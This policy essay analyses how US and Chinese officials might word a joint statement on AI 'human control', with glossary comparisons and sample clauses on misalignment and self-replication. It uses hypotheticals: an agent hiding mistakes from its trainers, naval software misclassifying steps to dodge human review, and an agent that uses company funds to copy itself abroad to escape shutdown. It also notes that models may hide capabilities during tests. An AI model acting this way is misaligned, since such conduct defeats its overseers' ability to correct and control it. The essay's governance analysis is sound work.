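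After the Beijing summit in May 2026, both governments said that they wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear theory, "strategic stability" describes a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they gave the phrase different meanings.

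The White House tied stability to "fairness and reciprocity" and to trade, calling two new boards on trade and investment its cornerstone. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said stability also required competition within "proper limits" and respect for China's "core interests", and that it rested on the three joint communiqués. That brought Taiwan into the definition. The Chinese account described Taiwan as the most important issue between the countries, whereas the White House fact sheet did not mention the island. The result gave Washington deals to advertise and Beijing a doctrine, and Liu described it as "a mutually useful ambiguity".

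By November the two sides had agreed to map out an action plan for putting the phrase into practice, Xinhua reported from Shenzhen. Xi also described the relationship as "grounded in respect, fairness and reciprocity", putting the Chinese condition of respect before the two American ones. In the same meeting he told Trump that the American side should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. The two sides' wording has become more similar, but the underlying disagreement has not changed. Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis wrote in DigiChina's forum on the May summit that the "constructive" language would hold only if the Trump administration kept up its recent pragmatism.

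The phrase is the closest precedent for the AI texts of 2026, because the two governments used the same words in separate documents and each explained them to its own public. It is too early, after six months, to say whether the phrase has failed.

### Testing the two sentences

Suppose the leaders issue a joint statement in Miami whose only line on the subject is "AI should always remain under human control". A year later, a journalist asks each government how it has kept its word.

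A Chinese official could point to the hundreds of chatbots that have completed official filing as evidence of human control. Xi has linked the phrase to this kind of regulation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a speech this year in which he called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to ensure that AI is always under human control. An American official could answer that a person decides on any nuclear launch and that the Pentagon requires human judgment over weapons. Each could also cite the other's kind of example, since China affirmed the nuclear launch principle in Lima, and American federal agencies have rules on which language models they may buy.

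Meanwhile, engineers at a company in either country find that an agent they are training leaves notes for its own later runs about hiding mistakes. They train against this and the notes stop, but they cannot tell whether the agent has stopped hiding mistakes or has only learned where they look. The company sells it to hospitals and banks. Both officials' answers are still true, because the chatbots have their filing numbers and the officer is still at the launch console.

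The sentence places no duty on the company, and if the engineers were accused of breaking it, they could reply that they are able to switch the agent off. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that people had already lost control, which is the outcome the sentence was supposed to prevent. The word "always" makes the promise sound strict without making it any easier to check.

A generous official could read the sentence as covering this case. In the speech that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes, Xi also wanted governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, collects such remarks as evidence that Beijing would cooperate. The wording allows the generous reading but does not require it.

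"Humans should decide on major military action" is a clearer version of what Bessent reported after Shenzhen. A government could not meet this standard by licensing chatbots, because regulators don't make military decisions, but it could do so by keeping an officer in the launch chain, at least for missiles. The wording therefore has the advantage of leaving governments fewer ways to claim success.

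A joint statement that requires humans to decide on "major" actions is weak because software could determine which actions count as major. Imagine a navy that uses software to manage patrols near a disputed coast. The software classifies each proposed step as routine or major and sends only the major ones to an admiral. In training it scored worse whenever an admiral caused a delay, so it has learned to classify steps as routine. Without consulting the admiral, it jams a radar, steers a tanker away from port and surrounds a customs vessel with drones. After forty such steps the other side is under blockade, which the UN's definition of aggression lists as an act of aggression, even though the admiral decided on every step the software classified as major.

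The sentence also leaves out civilian AI altogether, however badly it behaves.

| What a government does or allows | "AI should always remain under human control" | "Humans should decide on major military action" |
|---|---|---|
| It licenses every public chatbot | It can claim to honour the sentence | Irrelevant |
| It keeps an officer in the nuclear launch chain | It can claim to honour the sentence | It can claim to honour the sentence |
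| Its companies train agents that they cannot reliably correct | No provable breach until people lose control | No breach |
| Its software decides which naval actions are major | Arguable | No clear breach |
| Its software starts a war unprompted | Breach | Breach |

If the leaders want only one of the two sentences, the military one is safer, because readers would not mistake it for a promise about how companies train AI. Putting both in one statement could be the most misleading choice, because readers would take the precise military sentence as an explanation of the vague one and conclude that human control of AI means an officer's approval.

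### The case that a vague statement would do harm

The first danger is that a joint statement could give false reassurance, which worries people who want the talks to name loss of control. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, expected no treaty from the September dialogue but wanted the two sides to share their concerns about losing control of models and to discuss slowing the pace of development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* says several American specialists took the subject to China because they feared AI systems too autonomous and capable for people to "reliably oversee and correct". Neither source was judging a draft joint statement. But a sentence on human control would let both governments say they had dealt with the problem, and ministers who believe that seldom fund further work on it.

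A vague joint statement would not make specialists in either capital forget what they know. Chinese officials discuss loss of control in speeches and domestic policy, and American legislators have written it into bills. The finance and commerce officials who run the dialogue are more of a concern, because they would take their instructions from what the leaders had signed.

Vague texts also impose no duty to act. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. Some Chinese analysts also object to vagueness. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports the view of one of them, Jin, that China stayed out of the declaration partly because principles such as "responsible use" were vague. Jin accuses Washington of avoiding explicit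 obligations to keep "strategic ambiguity" about autonomous weapons. Jin's objection to vague principles would also apply to the sentence Xi proposed in Shenzhen.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that duties are the wrong thing to ask for. They borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which each government does what it already believes is in its own interest and tells the other about it. On their account, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the Lima announcement, because each would have kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons anyway.

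That explains Lima well, but it applies poorly to misalignment, because a company gains by selling a more capable agent before its competitors do, and its government gains from having the leading company. Parallel restraint is least dependable when it conflicts with the parties' interests, which is also when a duty would matter most.

Another objection is that loose wording invites accusations of bad faith. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) warned that Beijing could portray American arms sales to Taiwan as a breach of the consensus on "strategic stability" and use that to justify retaliation. A sentence on AI would allow similar accusations, which could be neither proved nor refuted. Beijing could say that an American drone programme violated human control, and Washington could say the same of a Chinese model that anyone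 can download and alter.

Clear wording does not prevent such quarrels, as the cyber promise showed. Washington and Beijing have also traded charges over Taiwan since 1979 while keeping their embassies open. But in the argument over cyber theft, Painter could compare the report with the promise and say that the report did not show a violation. With "human control" he would have had no standard to compare the facts against.

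### The case that it would help

Jake Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, defends starting small. He calls the Lima understanding the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI, though it appeared in separate readouts, and concedes that it may sound like an easy win. MacCarthy and Schonander also treat Lima as the model for whatever the new dialogue produces.

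The strongest practical argument for a statement is that it would give experts a mandate. Officials in both countries need permission to discuss sensitive work with a rival, and a sentence from the two presidents would provide it. This matters a good deal in China, where Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that everything now depended on carrying out the "consensus reached by the two heads of state". MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists exchange testing methods and ways to make models do what their users intend, including alignment, without bargaining over them. Human control is such a broad heading that nobody could object that these topics fall outside it.

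But the governments already have a broad mandate. Their September lists set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits", and another general phrase would add little to it. A loose mandate also failed in 2024, when the two sides came to Geneva with different agendas. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks a useful conversation now has to begin with both sides agreeing that the most extreme risks are real. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude more narrowly from the same meeting that the two sides should send matching delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. Both are right, but governments choose delegates to suit the subject, and one that reads "human control" as content regulation will send content regulators.

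A vague phrase can also be a starting point for further agreement. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar who wants to extend the Lima understanding to other nuclear powers, also wants to bring it to the UN, according to AI Safety in China. His centre, Tsinghua CISS, expects unofficial dialogues among scholars and retired officers to build a consensus that can later support official talks. It lists loss of control over advanced systems among the shared risks.

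The record so far is discouraging. Governments have added no operational detail to the Lima sentence in two years. The text on cyber theft did spread quickly, from a bilateral summit to the G20 in two months, but it was already specific when the two presidents announced it. On Taiwan, each government interpreted the unclear wording on its own, and their readings grew further apart.

The last argument for a joint statement is that it would require little of either government. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, so a sentence that creates no duty may be the only kind he would sign this year. YaleGlobal's article makes the general point that ambiguous agreements let governments save resources and status. A statement without obligations could at least get both leaders used to speaking about AI together, and Singer warns that there will "never be a good time"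 for this kind of diplomacy.

This would be a good reason to accept vague words only if clear ones were much harder to agree on, and they may not be. The two governments can name a danger without accepting a rule about it, and in 2023 both accepted the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on control and alignment.

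## Wording that would name the misalignment concern

The Bletchley sentence named the danger but did not define "control" or "alignment". Experts from China and the West have since written definitions of loss of control and proposed ways to act on it, so officials drafting a statement for Miami could use their wording.

### Two glossaries instead of one

Early in their unofficial talks, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts found that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other precisely (Brookings, 2025). Each team then wrote its own glossary so that the other could see where their definitions differed. The American entries are in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese ones start with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

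The teams took a long time to get to the term "loss of control". In Munich in February 2025 they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). On 20 January 2026 Tsinghua CISS released a report on loss of control alone. The American team added one term to its own list that day, almost certainly "loss of control".

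The American team defines loss of control as a context in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It lists misalignment among the possible causes, along with a capability for deception, self-improvement or self-replication. The Chinese definition, from Tsinghua CISS, is met if either the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

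Because of the "or", the Chinese scholarly definition counts misalignment as a loss of control even if an engineer can still switch the system off. An agent that rewrote its tests would be out of control under that definition but not under the US one, because its developers could stop it. Taken literally, the Chinese wording also covers an ordinary software bug. If a Chinese and a US official each followed their own side's glossary, they would report very different numbers of incidents, and the one who reported more might suspect the other of hiding something.

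Unlike the American entry, the Chinese one follows China's safety framework in counting terrorists' access to weapons knowledge as a loss of control. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays or arms the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it ordered the particular act. By analogy, a company that trains an AI agent and gives it tools has overall control of the agent, but it does not have effective control when the agent uploads a file that nobody asked for. Courts developed these tests to decide who is responsible, so the tests would help a judge more than an engineer who has to stop the agent.

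The American definition of human control over weapons is stricter than the Chinese one. The Brookings experts say that "meaningful human control" requires an informed decision, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a weapon that has passed proper tests. The Tsinghua group calls the phrase "not an official military term" and takes it to mean that a person confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as before a strike. An officer who confirmed a target after reading a misaligned assistant's summary would probably meet the Chinese standard but not the American one.

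Neither country's specialists have settled what control means. Mueller and Snell (2026) found that even researchers who write at length about loss of control seldom define control first. Mueller and Snell base their own definition on setting goals and achieving them.

### What the scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced joint texts, whereas the glossary teams had written parallel ones. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints their statement in English and Chinese. The signatories saw a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether", and wanted advanced AI to be "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent".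 The Chinese version uses *yitu* (意图) for "intent" and *duiqi* (对齐), "to line up", for "aligned", so a sentence about misalignment can be written in both languages.

The two versions could still be read differently, because the English asks governments to track AI "incidents" while the Chinese uses *shigu* (事故), which normally means an accident. The theft of a model, for example, is an incident but would not normally be called a *shigu*.

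IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), drawn up in Beijing in March, rules out any system that can replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help, or that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), drawn up in Venice six months later, lists "loss of human control" separately from malicious use. It also asks states for incident reporting, contingency plans and "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model comes close to a red line.

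The statement from the July 2025 Shanghai meeting used the strongest language. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) quotes its warning that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and that some current systems already show a "propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was among the signatories.

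The emphasis changed in 2026, when the group signed a declaration in London that deals mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration mentions loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead. Bessent spoke of the same non-state actors a month later, so even the scientists most worried about misalignment may have concluded that governments would listen first to a warning about misuse.

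The people who sign such texts chose to attend meetings about AI dangers, and they speak only for themselves. Their statements are good evidence that the wording exists in both languages, but weak evidence that either government would accept it.

### Three sample clauses

The clauses below are invented, and each is more precise than the one before. The first names the failure:

> The two sides recognise that an AI system may act against its developers' intent even when nobody has misused it, and that this endangers both countries.

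The next names an ability to watch for:

> Each side will ensure that the most capable models developed on its territory are tested before release for the ability to copy themselves to other computers without permission, and will show the other side how it runs the tests.

The last requires an action:

> If an AI system copies itself, against its instructions, to computers outside its developer's control, the developer's government will notify the other government within 48 hours of learning of it, even if the copy has done no harm.

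The four questions about human control have clearer answers here than they did for the sentences the leaders have used so far.

| | Failure clause | Capability clause | Notification clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the control? | Developers, by implication | Developers, with their government overseeing the tests | Developers, with a government that must speak up when they lose it |
| Over what? | The behaviour of any AI system | One ability of the most capable models | Where a system runs |
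| Against which failure? | Misalignment | An ability that would make loss of control possible | An escape that has already begun |
| How could anyone check? | There is no promise to check | Compare test methods, and repeat the tests on published models | Compare the notices with what turns up on outside servers |

The failure clause would require the smallest concession. The United States accepted nearly the same idea at Bletchley, and Trump objects to regulation, which the clause does not contain. By agreeing to it, however, he would admit that American products may act against their makers' wishes, and the senators who want a federal law on loss of control would quote him.

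With such wording, Beijing could no longer answer a question about human control by pointing to its list of filed chatbots. It might also have to decide what it means by the term. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech says it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in the age of AI.

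The clause is deliberately narrow. It excludes a drone that attacks exactly the people its developers wanted to kill and a chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan, because both are acting as their developers intended. These cases raise serious questions, but a sentence that also covered them would be as vague as the one Xi proposed.

Washington would find the capability clause harder to accept than the failure clause, because someone would have to make every leading developer take the test. That is hard to reconcile with a system that Bessent described as voluntary. Showing the tests to Chinese experts could also reveal what American testers know how to look for.

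China has laid groundwork that goes beyond its chatbot rules. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication and strategic deception. An accompanying report evaluated 18 leading models against these criteria. Companies do not have to follow the framework, so Beijing would have to turn it into a binding rule.

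The clause would also expose China more than the United States, because Chinese developers publish most of their models. An American laboratory could repeat the tests at home, but Chinese testers could not do the same with the leading American models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to restrain Chinese competitiveness under the cover of risk reduction. The wording should therefore cover only a model that copies itself, since anyone may copy a published model without breaking a rule.

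Chinese and Western scientists agree that the ability is worth watching. The steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) included Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua alongside Bengio and Russell. But such a test measures ability rather than inclination, and a model that recognises it may hide what it can do, so a pass is only modestly reassuring, though a failure is good reason for alarm.

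The notification clause would be the hardest for both governments to accept. Washington would first have to learn of the event, and no general federal rule requires companies to report one. It would then have to tell its main rival that a valuable American model was running on someone else's server. Beijing would have to admit an embarrassing failure within two days to a government whose calls it has sometimes declined. Both would probably demand an exemption for their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

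Rivals have made such a promise before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each accepted the embarrassment of reporting such an incident because silence could have been much worse. The US and Chinese governments have yet to decide whether an escaped AI agent belongs in the same class of incident.

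### An agent that copies itself

Suppose an American company uses an AI agent to maintain its software and instructs it to stay on the company's own machines. The agent learns that a planned shutdown will interrupt its work, so it rents three outside servers through the company's payment account and copies itself to them. One of the servers is in Guizhou, a Chinese province with many data centres. Four days later, engineers notice the copies, which have done no damage. They delete two, but the firm that owns the Guizhou server does not answer their emails.

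In November Bessent described the planned channel as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also reported. Whether this event belongs in that channel depends on what an official means by human control.

If human control means control of the system, it clearly is an incident. By the Chinese glossary's definition, the company lost control when the agent left the company's machines. By the American definition, the loss of control is clearest for the Guizhou copy, which nobody can now direct. Whether the incident is "serious" is a separate question. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds no definition that policymakers could act on, and proposes the grades of deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The two deleted copies look like a deviation.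 The Guizhou copy might become something worse if it stayed out of reach, and a phone call between governments is the obvious way to prevent that.

If human control means control of the decision to use force, it has not been lost, because nobody used force and officers could still refuse. An official from either defence ministry could reasonably question the need for a call. That would change if the copy got into a military network. The American glossary's entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" includes a technical failure that governments cannot halt quickly, but a warning at that point would be late.

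If control means control by the state, the answers are the most awkward, because each government would find a different offence. MacCarthy and Schonander note that in July 2026 the United States was still limiting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. If the agent ran on a model like that, the Guizhou copy could be an illegal export, and American officials might well keep quiet until they had recovered it. China's chatbot rules would not apply, because the copy offers no service to the Chinese public, but security officers would still have found an unexplained American program on a Chinese machine.

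They might suspect an American operation. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for "hostile intent". She wants stronger communication about major AI incidents partly for that reason. The Washington official best placed to prevent the misunderstanding has a legal reason to say nothing.

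Of the sample clauses, the failure clause describes the event accurately but doesn't require anyone to call. Under the capability clause, the company would have learned before release that its model could do this, and might then have kept the agent away from the payment account. Under the notification clause, Washington would have to call, but only after it learned of the copying. If the company told the federal government at once, Beijing would hear by the sixth day. If it waited the 15 days that California allows for reporting a critical incident, assuming the event even qualified, the call could come three weeks after the copying. The notification clause needs a domestic reporting rule to work.

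Suppose a criminal with a stolen password told the agent to copy itself. The evidence on the servers would look the same as if the agent had acted on its own, and investigators might need a week to find out who gave the order. A clause that applies only when an agent acts "against its instructions" would let a government wait for their findings before giving notice. The notification clause should therefore depend on what people can see straight away and also cover copying "for reasons not yet known", much as the 1971 agreement covers "unexplained" incidents. The failure clause should still name misalignment, since otherwise the channel could end up being used only for hacking.

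### What the dialogue should cover

The exchange without bargaining that MacCarthy and Schonander proposed in July 2026 has the narrowest agenda. It would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on open-source developers. Its initial list of technical risks consists of help with cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures, such as defective code or mistaken advice, that could cripple critical infrastructure.

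Loss of control is not on that list by name, though alignment appears among the remedies the specialists might compare. The agent in Guizhou would presumably come under reliability, together with chatbots that make up facts. That is a poor fit, because a chatbot that invents a fact has made a mistake, whereas the agent competently carried out its own plan. Testers would look for the two problems in different ways. Sun Chenghao's list, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, is better on this point because it treats loss of control over advanced systems, hallucinations and the difficulty of interpreting large models as separate technical risks that both countries share.

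Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, his list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by non-state actors. They think this is more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase of the talks. The list also doesn't comfortably cover the agent in Guizhou, which attacked nobody and rented its servers, with no thief involved. Chris McGuire would go further, seeking limits on development, though he too wants the talks to stay on AI safety.

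The case for keeping negotiation out of the expert talks is that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for it. MacCarthy and Schonander expect red lines only after the two sides gradually build confidence. But experts who may only exchange methods cannot promise to contact each other about an emergency. The proposal leaves some room for such a promise, because it suggests "perhaps" adding a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. A notification clause could start as that commitment, with a written list of urgent events.

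Commentators also disagree about who should attend. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the party's most senior leaders, and worry that he would make the exchange political. Triolo thinks such authority helps if both sides also bring people who understand AI, cyber operations and laboratories. That seems right for the incident channel in particular, because a specialist can tell whether a copy is dangerous but would hardly dare tell a foreign government without permission from above.

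Some Chinese writers object to the definitions themselves. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS argues that AI, unlike climate change, lacks measurable indicators, and that this uncertainty turns the assessment of AI risk into "strategic gamesmanship". According to the commentary, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The objection applies to any attempt to rank the risks of AI, but much less to a list of events, because investigators from either country could establish whether a copy of the agent was on the server in Guizhou.

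A list can still miss things nobody thought of, and officials who have never used a channel may hesitate to use it in an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the second point in its full title, which calls for "a habit of talking". Tsinghua CISS, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and others held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai in July 2025, so some of the people who could design an exercise already know each other. Officials could begin with an invented case like the one above, so that neither government would have to admit anything.
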